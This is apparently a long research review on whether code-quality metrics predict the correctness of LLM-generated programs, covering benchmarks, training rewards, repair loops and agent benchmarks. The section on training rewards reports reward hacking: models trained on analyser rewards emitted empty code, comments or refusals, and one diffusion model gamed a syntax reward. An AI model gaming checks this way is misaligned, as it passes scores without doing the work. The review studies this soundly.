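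They also used simple statistical models to calculate how predictable each function's structure was, a measure related to LM-CC's starting point. With length held constant, less predictable human-written code had slightly more suspected defects, with a correlation of 0.06 in Python. For DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen in Python, the sign was reversed, at −0.18 and −0.14, because their most predictable output was often boilerplate with recurring faults. A predictability measure can thus change direction from one author to another, as program length did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in the York experiment.

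Length also distorts comparisons between human and generated code. The generated functions averaged 6.6 lines in Python, compared with 12.8 for the human ones, and the gap was similar in Java and larger in C. The generated functions also scored 7 to 10 points higher on the Maintainability Index. Halving the number of lines alone adds 6.6 points, so most of this advantage follows from the formula. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models wrote less because they left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. If so, omitting parts that a correct program may need raised their scores.

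Newer models may not have this advantage. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 of their more troublesome tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its functions averaged 99% of the length of the human-written ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. Under the index's formula, length and volume differences of that size change the score by less than one point in Python and Java, and by about three in C.

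## Static analysis of 65,663 programs by 73 models

In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Jue Huang, Tarek Mahmud, Meiru Che and Guowei Yang ran three static-analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that already had pass or fail labels from LiveCodeBench. The labels let them check whether code with worse scores fails more often, which Improta and colleagues couldn't do because they ran no tests. LiveCodeBench is also the set of contest problems on which Sharifloo and colleagues found a link between complexity and failure.

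### Three tools and two sets of programs

The programs come from LiveCodeBench's public archive, which holds submissions from 73 models for up to 1,055 problems. The benchmark labels each problem easy, medium or hard. The archive has ten programs per model and problem, and Huang and colleagues kept the first. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best include OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

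Pylint sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring suggestions (signs of needlessly complex structure), warnings (questionable usage) and errors (mistakes that may crash the program). SonarQube counts maintainability, reliability and security issues, and Radon computes the structural metrics. SonarQube found almost no security issues, which is unsurprising because contest programs rarely open files, run shell commands or handle passwords.

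Huang and colleagues analysed the data twice, once with all the programs and once with only those that passed. A failed program may be short and simple because it lacks branches or whole steps, and this could make a model that often fails look tidy. They also converted counts into rates:

findings per 100 lines = 100 × (total findings in a group) / (total source lines in the group)

Source lines exclude comments and blank lines. The formula sums over the whole group before dividing, so long programs influence the rate more than short ones.

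### Passing programs were longer and scored as more maintainable

With all models and problems pooled, the programs that passed were longer on average than those that failed, and had somewhat more comments and blank lines. They also had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues. Pylint's convention findings separated the two groups best, while its errors, warnings and refactoring suggestions overlapped more. Huang and colleagues chart these distributions without giving a correlation or prediction accuracy, so it is unclear how well any of these metrics would predict whether a program passes.

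Between models, the ones with higher pass rates generally wrote longer code, and often more complex code, with more convention and refactoring findings.

The passing programs had a higher Maintainability Index even though they were longer and the formula penalises length. Comments are a likely reason, since Radon adds up to 29 points for them on the 100-point scale. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs of nearly the same length, averaging 46 and 48 source lines, but Gemini's scored 70 and DeepSeek's 43. Gemini wrote about 17 comment lines per program, or about a fifth of its lines, while DeepSeek wrote almost none. Gemini's comments added roughly 23 points, which is most of the gap, but had no effect on whether its programs passed the tests.

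### Within one model, the passing programs were mostly shorter

Huang and colleagues publish detailed averages for ten models, the best from each organisation. These allow a narrower comparison of all of a model's programs at one difficulty level with the ones that passed. The table shows the results for hard problems. The fourth column is the average number of Pylint findings divided by the average number of lines, using the published averages.

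| Model | Source lines, all | Source lines, passing | Findings per 100 lines, all | Findings per 100 lines, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| Kimi k1.6 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 42.1 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 45.3 | 45.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 49.7 | 46.7 | 124.7 | 127.3 |
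| EXAONE 4.0 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3 | 43.9 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| Mistral Large | 25.7 | 32.3 | 30.9 | 31.7 |

On hard problems, passing programs were shorter than the model's average program for eight of the ten models. The same was true of all ten models on medium problems and eight on easy problems, though the differences on easy problems were tiny and the other two models showed none. So the pooled result, that passing programs are longer, reverses in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and difficulty. The gap between passing and failing programs is also larger than the table shows, because "all" includes the programs that passed. For example, if half of Gemini's programs for hard problems passed, the failed ones averaged about 54 lines.

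Average complexity appears to fall much more steeply. On hard problems, it drops from 15.92 for all of o3's programs to 13.45 for those that passed, and from 13.05 to 7.10 for Claude Opus 4. I would not rely on these drops, because the two published tables probably calculate complexity in different ways. The line counts are safer evidence. On easy problems, Claude's average complexity falls from 8.16 to 3.54, but its average length barely changes (9.93 and 9.91 lines) and its Pylint findings stay at 5.70. This suggests that nearly all of its easy programs passed. If 95% did, the other 5% would need an average complexity of about 96 to produce the drop, which is implausible for programs of about ten lines.

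### Task difficulty, unfinished programs and the mix of models

Task difficulty could explain why the passing programs are shorter, since hard problems need more code and defeat more models.

Failures cluster on particular problems. Sharifloo and colleagues gave 175 LiveCodeBench problems to six models, and each model failed between 31% and 63% of them. All six models failed on 35 of the problems, compared with about two expected if each model's failures had fallen on problems at random.

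Harder tasks also bring more static-analysis findings, whoever writes the code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) measured task complexity by the cyclomatic complexity of a reference solution, and compared it with the strength of "code smells", which are signs of poor structure. The correlation was above 0.9 for every model and for human-written code too. (Correlations that high probably come from averages over groups of tasks.)

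Comparing programs within the same difficulty label removes only part of this effect. "Hard" covers a wide range of problems, and a model tends to solve the easier ones, so its passing programs should be shorter even within one label.

Wrong programs can also be short, because the model omitted a branch or stopped partway. Mistral Large may be an example, since its programs for hard problems average 25.7 lines, the fewest of the ten models, while those that pass average 32.3. Huang and colleagues caution that weaker models have few passing programs on hard problems, so averages over them are unstable.

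*Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) found a more extreme case of simple code that fails. Nine open models wrote solutions to 2,707 LeetCode problems in up to 12 languages. The weakest, Stable-Code-Instruct-3B, had an average correctness of 0.7% but the best structural quality score, 0.588 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between correctness and structural quality is about −0.1 across all nine models but about 0.6 without that one, so nine models are too few to settle even its direction. Compile errors made up 63% of the failures. A compiler would catch these without a test suite, but a program that fails to compile can still have excellent structural scores.

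The mix of models can reconcile the pooled result with the results for single models. Suppose, in an invented example, that two models write 100 programs each:

| Model | Programs that pass | Average lines | Programs that fail | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 15 | 80 | 18 |
| Strong | 80 | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| Both together | 100 | 27 | 100 | 21.6 |

Passing programs are shorter than failing ones within each model, but longer when the models are pooled, because most of the passing programs come from the model that writes longer programs. Something similar probably happened in the LiveCodeBench data, where the better models did write longer programs. Anyone judging a program by its length or complexity would therefore draw opposite conclusions depending on whether they knew which model wrote it.

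Comparing programs written for the same task removes differences in task difficulty. In *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Ashrafi (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solve all 164 HumanEval tasks under six set-ups, ranging from a single prompt to a chain of model calls that plan, write, review and debug. Three of the set-ups produced much longer programs. With GPT-4o, each of these had a median of eight source lines, compared with five for each of the other three.

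The gap remained when Ashrafi kept only the tasks that a model solved under all six set-ups (127 for GPT-4o and 124 for GPT-4o mini), so the complexity scores here mostly reflect how the model was asked to work. For one task, finding the largest element of a list, GPT-4o mini wrote two lines under the three lean set-ups and ten lines, with type checks and an explicit loop, under the other three. All six programs passed. The heavier set-ups did not have higher pass rates overall.

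### What changes when findings are counted per 100 lines

Qwen3's passing programs average 5.19 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones, but findings per 100 lines fall from 45.68 to 33.78. Qwen3's code therefore appears worse on hard problems if findings are counted per program, but better if they are counted per line.

Both trends appear if some findings occur once per program and others accumulate with length. For example, Pylint reports a missing description at the top of a file only once, however long the file is. A fixed 1.9 findings per program plus 29 for every 100 lines reproduces Qwen3's averages on easy and hard problems. This formula is only approximate, since it predicts 9.3 findings on medium problems, where the actual average was 10.24. The rate per 100 lines falls as programs grow because the fixed part is spread over more lines. Dividing by length is therefore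 a cruder correction than the partial correlations in the previous section, and it can make long programs look better than they are.

The same thing happens when passing programs are compared with all programs. On hard problems, passing programs from seven of the ten models had fewer Pylint findings per program, but those from nine of the ten had more per 100 lines, as the table above shows. Most of these differences are small, and shorter programs would produce them even if passing and failing code were equally tidy.

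On hard problems, five models' passing programs had more Pylint errors on average than all their programs, four models' had fewer, and one model's had the same number. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.51 errors in its passing programs and 0.40 across all its programs. Pylint's errors are meant to be mistakes that can crash a program, so they should be the findings most closely tied to failure, but many of these are probably false alarms. Contest sites often supply standard names such as `List`, so a program can use them without importing them, but Pylint reports an undefined variable.

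### The same analysis on HumanEval

Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models and found that the better models were less likely to write longer and more complex code than in the first analysis. A higher pass rate also more often went with a higher Maintainability Index, fewer SonarQube maintainability issues, and fewer Pylint findings, especially warnings and errors.

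Task size may explain much of the difference. HumanEval's tasks need far less code than LiveCodeBench's, so a stronger model has less to add. The LiveCodeBench finding that better models write longer code would be a poor guide to judging HumanEval programs, even though both benchmarks consist of short Python problems.

### A correlation of 0.075 in C#

In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad adapted 85 HumanEval tasks to C# and tested four models that are now old: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3. They found a correlation of 0.075 between correctness and a composite quality score, and concluded that correctness and structural quality are "empirically orthogonal", meaning unrelated.

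The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 16 of the 340 programs failed any test. When about 5% of programs fail, even a difference of half a standard deviation in quality between passing and failing programs produces a correlation of about 0.1. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.18 if the 340 programs are independent, but it should be wider because they come from only 85 tasks.

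Correctness is also one of the five parts averaged into the quality score. The other four are cyclomatic complexity, nesting, naming and "professionalism" (documentation comments and checks for missing values). Ghalandarian and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and leave a score without correctness to future work. The overlap should raise the correlation, so the other four parts may have no relation to correctness, or a slightly negative one.

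This matters more for their finding that GPT-4's quality "collapses" when it fails, from 39.5 on the tasks it solved to 22.4 on the six it didn't. The published averages imply that its programs for those six tasks passed about 49% of their tests. Correctness makes up a fifth of the score, so the failed tests account for about 10 points of the 17-point drop. The rest could reflect a real decline in structure, but that evidence comes from only six programs.

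Ghalandarian and colleagues' most useful result, on task difficulty, is that when one model wrote a more complex program for a task, other models tended to do so too. For every pair of models, the correlation in complexity across tasks was between 0.63 and 0.69, so the complexity of one model's programs accounts for 40% to 48% of the variation in the other's. They sensibly recommend comparing complexity only within a task, or against a baseline for that task.

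### Sonar's study of Java programs

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) is a study by Sonar, which sells SonarQube. Five models each wrote programs for 4,442 Java tasks, and the researchers checked every program against about 550 SonarQube rules. They found "no direct correlation" between how often a model's programs pass tests and how many issues its working programs contain, and they recommend static analysis as a safeguard for generated code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, treats Sonar's study as grey literature because a vendor wrote it.

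The published "issues per passing task" is the number of issues in *all* of a model's programs, divided by the pass rate times 4,442, the number of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4 this is 7,225 / (0.7704 × 4,442), or 2.11. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025) shows that the pass rates come from only 543 of the tasks. The numerator therefore includes issues from programs that failed and from 3,899 programs that nobody tested. The figure can't show how many issues a passing program has, although the abstract describes it that way.

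| Model | Pass rate | Lines of code | Issues | "Issues per passing task" | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 370,816 | 7,225 | 2.11 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 288,126 | 6,576 | 2.04 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 209,994 | 5,476 | 1.77 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 196,927 | 5,159 | 1.89 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 120,288 | 3,903 | 1.45 | 32.5 |

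"No direct correlation" is also a strange description of these figures. In any pair of the five models, the one with the higher pass rate has more issues in total but fewer per 1,000 lines. A buyer could therefore use the same data to argue that better models write worse code or that they write better code. Program length explains both rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about three times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B but had nearly twice as many issues, so it had more issues in total and fewer per line. The same pattern appears in Qwen3's easy and hard programs.

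The link between pass rate and length is weaker in later data from Sonar. Sarkar reports in *New data on code quality*, a post on the company's blog, that pass rates for newer models generally rose with length and complexity, but with large exceptions. GPT-5.2 High wrote 974,379 lines, about 52% more than Opus 4.5 Thinking, but had a lower pass rate (80.7% against 83.6%). Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.7% with short code of low cognitive complexity, though it had the most issues per line of the recent models.

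Sonar's public leaderboard reports issues relative to lines of code, which favours models that write longer programs whenever the number of issues grows more slowly than program length. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, the leaderboard puts tasks for which a model gives no usable answer in a separate category instead of counting them as wrong.

Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that maintainability and security rose with capability, but efficiency did not. This agrees better with Huang and colleagues' HumanEval results than with their LiveCodeBench results. The finding may help someone choose a model, but an association across thirteen models doesn't show that the more maintainable of two programs for the same task is more likely to work.

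## Metrics as training rewards and repair targets

Most of the programs discussed so far came from models that were not trained or asked to improve their scores. The York feedback method is an exception, since it asks for different complexity values. But a developer can also reward a model during training for code that scores well, or send code back to a model until an analyser reports no more problems. The model may then improve the score without improving the code.

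### A function that does nothing

A model trained only to improve its structural metrics could learn to write this:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    pass
```

The function has no decision points, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1, the minimum. Radon finds no operators or operands in it, so its Halstead volume and estimated number of bugs are both 0. The formula for the Maintainability Index takes the logarithm of the volume, which is undefined at zero. But the index rises without limit as the volume approaches zero, so on a scale capped at 100 the natural score is 100. The correct loop scored 74.3 and the correct one-liner 88.4.

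This function is wrong for every list because it never returns a number. Replacing `pass` with `return 0` would make it correct for every list without adults, so it would pass some tests, but none of the scores would change.

Kadam cites a 2026 study of research software in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index and had no code smells.

Reference-based metrics are harder to fool this way. The empty function has seven symbols and the six-line reference has 24, so the length penalty alone keeps the empty function's BLEU score below 0.09. A model rewarded for BLEU would score higher by copying the style of typical solutions, but a near copy of the reference can still be wrong, as with the mutant that has the wrong comparison sign and scores 0.88.

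### Training on an analyser's verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a program, a procedure gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded programs more likely. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAL, a method that uses static analysis for part of the reward.

Their quality reward is 1 if a detector finds no problems in the program and 0 otherwise. For security, they wrote detectors that trace whether unchecked user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations (notes on what kind of value each variable holds).

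In early experiments they trained a model on the quality reward alone. It learned to produce empty code or comments, which have nothing for a detector to find. Yao and colleagues therefore added tests to the reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

A program that fails to run gets −1 instead. The method overview describes a plain average of the two parts, so α = 0.5.

An average can still favour a wrong program over a correct one. Suppose the age counter has ten tests, three of which use lists without adults. A version that always returns 0, with type annotations added, passes those three tests and gives MyPy nothing to report, so its reward is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. The correct six-line loop passes all ten tests but has no annotations, which MyPy reports as a problem, so its reward is 0.5. Writing correct programs with annotations is still the best strategy, with a reward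 of 1, but a model that seldom writes correct programs may first learn to add annotations to wrong ones.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with each part of the reward alone and with both together. The table shows the results for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion) on 519 programming problems. "Clean" means MyPy found no problems.

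| Reward | 0.5B: pass tests | 0.5B: clean | 0.5B: both | 7B: pass tests | 7B: clean | 7B: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.0% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Combined | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With the quality reward alone, 518 of the small model's 519 programs were clean, but only 23 passed their tests. The large model lost much less correctness, probably because it could satisfy MyPy by adding annotations, which don't change what a program does. So a quality-only reward doesn't always destroy correctness, but it includes nothing to prevent that loss.

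The combined reward gave the best joint results for both models, and here it did not reduce correctness compared with tests alone. On a set of security-sensitive tasks, however, the small model's pass rate was lower with the combined reward (58.5%) than with tests only (73.2%).

On 85 database tasks, training on tests alone raised the large model's pass rate from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the share of its programs that the detector judged secure fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The tests did not penalise insecure queries, so training did not discourage them. The combined reward gave a pass rate of 85.9%, only slightly lower, and no security findings. This is a good reason to use static analysis alongside tests.

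These results give little support for using static analysis in place of tests. Before training, 68% of the large model's clean programs passed their tests, compared with 59% of all its programs, so a clean verdict was mild evidence that a program worked. After training with the combined reward, both figures were 67%. Nearly every program was clean by then, so a clean verdict barely helped identify the working ones.

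In one of the paper's examples, the two parts of the reward improve at different speeds. Partway through training, the small model had learned to write database queries that resist injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in ordinary input. But it still joined two price conditions with AND where the task called for OR, so the program was secure but gave the wrong answer.

Kadam points out that Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same detectors they had used in the reward. The high "clean" figures therefore show that the models learned to satisfy those detectors, but not that a programmer would find the code easier to maintain.

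*PurpCode* (2025) reports the same failure in security training, where models learned that generating no code is always "secure". It changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals receive a reward because models should refuse malicious requests. But on a single secure-coding task, refusing still has the higher expected reward if the model's chance of writing secure code is below 80%. The training also includes tasks that reward usefulness, which should counteract this.

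Evaluations can guard against the same trick. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports an "Effective Safety Rate", which gives a secure program less credit if it doesn't work.

### Five rewards compared

Running tests during training is slow, and on hard tasks most programs fail all of them and earn nothing, so the model has little to learn from. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, asked whether cheaper rewards could do the job. They compared five:

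- format: the response has the expected layout
- syntax: the code parses
- similarity: the code resembles a reference solution
- static checking: the code satisfies a static analyser
- execution: the code passes tests

They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the hard tasks from a large coding dataset. Two were ordinary language models, which write from left to right. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, were diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in or revise many positions at once. They then measured each model's pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP, versions of both with extra tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), and LiveCodeBench.

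The table averages the change in pass@1 over these five benchmarks, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static checking | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

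Static checking was the best reward for three of the four models, and for some models it cut training time by up to half compared with execution. This is the strongest evidence for a code metric in this section. A model that learns to avoid undefined names and mismatched types should write fewer programs that crash.

Still, the effects are small. Static checking's lead over execution on Seed-Coder averages 0.14 points, while a single HumanEval task accounts for 0.6 points. Ouyang and colleagues also chose the hard tasks because execution rewards are sparsest there, which favours the alternatives, and execution might do better on easier tasks. The evidence that static checking is a good reward comes only from tests run afterwards, which showed higher pass rates, and on Qwen2.5-Coder the same reward lowered the average.

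The shallower rewards show the risk more clearly. DiffuCoder's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 65.2% to 49.4% when it was rewarded only for producing code that parses, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking. The similarity reward raised DiffuCoder's HumanEval score by 3.7 points, which would look like a success on its own, but nearly halved its LiveCodeBench score, from 13.4% to 7.1%.

Adding tests to a simple reward doesn't always fix it. When its format and execution rewards were summed, DiffuCoder scored 47.6% on HumanEval, worse than with either reward alone. It did better when Ouyang and colleagues introduced the rewards in stages, moving from format to syntax, then static checking, then execution as the model's score on each passed a threshold. The best schedule brought the HumanEval score back to 64.6%, just under the untrained model's score, and slightly raised the scores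 on MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

### Sending findings back to the model

A repair loop revises one program at a time without changing the model. An analyser inspects the program, the model receives the findings and writes a new version, and the process repeats.

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, built such a loop around GPT-4o, Pylint and the Python security checker Bandit. They used 470 tasks, nearly all with tests. Each finding has a weight, from 10 to 30 for a security problem and 3 for anything else. A program that passes all its tests scores minus the total weight of its findings, and a program that fails any test scores minus infinity. The loop keeps a new version only if it scores at least as high as the old one, and runs for at most ten rounds.

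When the model received two findings per round, the share of programs with a Bandit warning fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%. The other settings gave similar results.

The rise in the pass rate doesn't show that fixing warnings makes programs correct. When a program failed its tests, GPT-4o also received details of the failure and could use them to repair the program. The pass rate also could not fall, because the loop replaced a passing program only with another passing one. Blyth and colleagues measured the pass rate with the same tests that controlled the loop, and they acknowledge that a program can be fitted to its tests without being correct.

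The gate offered no protection for the nearly two thirds of original programs that failed their tests. If both the old and the new version fail, the loop keeps the one with fewer or milder findings, regardless of how either program behaves.

The paper's own example of a repair shows why that matters. A function counts the rows in a database table, and it builds its query by inserting the table's name into the text. Bandit warns that an attacker could exploit this. GPT-4o's repair puts a question mark in the query and supplies the table's name separately, which is the standard defence for ordinary values. But SQLite, the database used here, doesn't accept a placeholder for a table's name. The query fails every time, the function catches the error, and the caller gets no count. Blyth and colleagues present this version as having resolved two problems. (They show it to illustrate the prompt,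 and working tests would stop the loop from replacing a passing program with it.)

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) found that when an analyser's warning conflicts with the task, models tend to follow the warning and break the program. The paper recommends removing such warnings before the model sees them and using analyser guidance for problems with a local fix.

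The findings that are easiest to remove are also the least related to failure. In Blyth and colleagues' two-finding setting, the share of programs with a style finding fell from 86% to 18%, while the share with a Pylint error fell only from 21% to 16%. Many of the remaining errors concerned libraries that Pylint could not import, which may be due more to the computer it ran on than to the code.

### The same number of model calls

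A repair loop with ten rounds can make ten times as many model calls as a single attempt, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls, as with the plain retries in the York experiment.

Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve. The review lists 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also improved in 257 of these and was not reported in 161. In one study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a security analyser.

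Kadam then compared ten techniques on four models, with equal numbers of calls. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n separate programs, a filter removes those that fail the example tests in the task description, and the rest are ranked by analyser findings to select one. The repair loop, based on Blyth and colleagues', showed the model up to three findings per round and kept a revision only if it passed the example tests and had fewer findings.

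The table gives results for four calls, and for a single attempt where that matters. The HumanEval+ and contest results are pass@1. The contests took place after July 1, 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on them.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines, best-of-4 | Issues, loop | HumanEval+, single | HumanEval+, best-of-4 | HumanEval+, loop | New contests, single | New contests, loop |
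|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 96.4% | 98.1% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.8 | 11.3 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.2 | 10.2 | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20.7 | 10.8 | 89.2% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 23.0% | 22.3% |

The loop's code had roughly half as many maintainability issues as best-of-4's. But SonarQube, which counted the issues, also used reports from the analysers that drove the loop. On four measures that didn't use those reports (cognitive complexity, a judge model's ratings and two security benchmarks that run the code), the loop was clearly better than best-of-4 in one of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in five. The judge rated the loop's code lower than best-of-4's for all four models.

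*REFINE* (2026) found a similar gap in a multi-agent system for restructuring code. The system reliably reduced the number of code smells, but maintainability, Halstead effort and program length did not improve uniformly.

On HumanEval+, the loop lowered Gemma 4 31B's score 9.94 points below its single-attempt score, even though every accepted revision had passed the example tests. Three of the four models lost at least five points. None had a clear loss on the new contests. A drop of 9.94 points would have been noticeable there, but one of less than about six points could have been missed.

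Kadam offers two explanations. The models may have seen HumanEval's solutions in training, so a first attempt could be a memorised answer that any revision is likely to make worse. Or the two models at about 96% may have had little room to improve. The contest results are consistent with both explanations. The loop itself may still be partly at fault, because Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 75.2% to 66.2% with it on a benchmark of large programming tasks released in July 2026.

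Security metrics can also improve without a matching improvement in the quality they are meant to measure. In a separate comparison on Gemma 4 31B, Kadam tested 29 published techniques for writing secure code. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of them produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure.

Kadam is the paper's only author, and Kadam's employer paid for the experiments. The paper discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 screened the studies and extracted their results, and that language models helped to draft the text. A second person who checked a sample agreed with the model on the direction of an effect 79% of the time, so the counts from the review are approximate. The experiments don't depend on that extraction, but Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested and the main judge of readability.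 A judge model from OpenAI gave broadly similar ratings, which makes favouritism less of a worry.

### Tests first, then metrics

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for programming. For writing code from a description, it recommends test results as the main reward whenever the code can be run. It recommends adding a reward for similarity to a reference solution only while passing programs are rare, and counting ratings of softer qualities only once a program has passed.

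Checking tests before metrics matters more than how the two are weighted. If a program must pass every test before its metrics count, the function that always returns 0 gets a reward of 0 in the ten-test example instead of 0.65, and the correct loop scores higher with or without annotations. A metric can then rank two programs that both pass. Choosing the one-line age counter over the six-line version for its higher Maintainability Index does no harm, because both are correct.

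Ranking the programs that pass the tests by their metrics is safe only as far as the tests are sound and thorough. If every test happened to use a list without adults, the function that returns 0 would pass them all, and structural metrics would then rank it above every correct program. Metrics that reward short, simple code tend to favour programs that leave out untested cases. The more programs a model writes, the more likely it is that an incorrect one passes the tests by leaving out such cases. Kadam found that best-of-n lost correctness on HumanEval+ for both Gemma models as the number of samples grew, as expected with an imperfect filter. A developer who ranks programs by their metrics should therefore keep some tests out of the selection and run them on the top-ranked program.

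## Code structure and later failures when agents extend a program

The Maintainability Index and cognitive complexity were designed to assess how easy code is to maintain. Most experiments on generated code score each program once, against a fixed specification, so they don't test the metrics for that purpose. A metric might identify a program that passes every current test but is so tangled that the next change breaks it.

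The best case for metrics is that they might predict failures when agents later extend a program. To support that case, a score computed before a change has to predict test results after it, and should do so better than a line count does.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in all. At the first checkpoint, a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and must extend its program. The agent keeps its files between checkpoints, but not the earlier conversation.

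In one problem, the agent must write a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python throughout its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

The specifications describe only commands, inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the program's structure. It never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes all of its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can keep every later checkpoint from being strictly solved.

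**Structural erosion** is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = cyclomatic complexity of f × √(source lines of f)

Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and eight with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have 5 × √25 = 25 each, so the erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If a programmer splits the large function into four with complexities of 5 or 6, the erosion drops to 0, although the program has the same decision points and behaves the same way.

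**Verbosity** is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT 5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own code, which used a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

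For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, twice the repositories' 0.34, and an average verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the repositories with enough history to tell. Agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the changes between two sampled commits could be anything from a one-line fix to months of work.

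### Erosion and the next checkpoint

As the problems progressed, erosion rose and the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Later checkpoints also have more requirements, so erosion and failures could rise together even if neither affected the other. The correlation alone therefore does not establish the preliminary finding reported in *slop code bench*, an early announcement of the benchmark, that "advancement is constrained when structural erosion accumulates".

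In a more direct test, Orlanski and colleagues correlated measures of the code at one checkpoint with the pass rate and dollar cost at the next (reported in an appendix to the paper).

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Average complexity | −0.046 | 0.218 |
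| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
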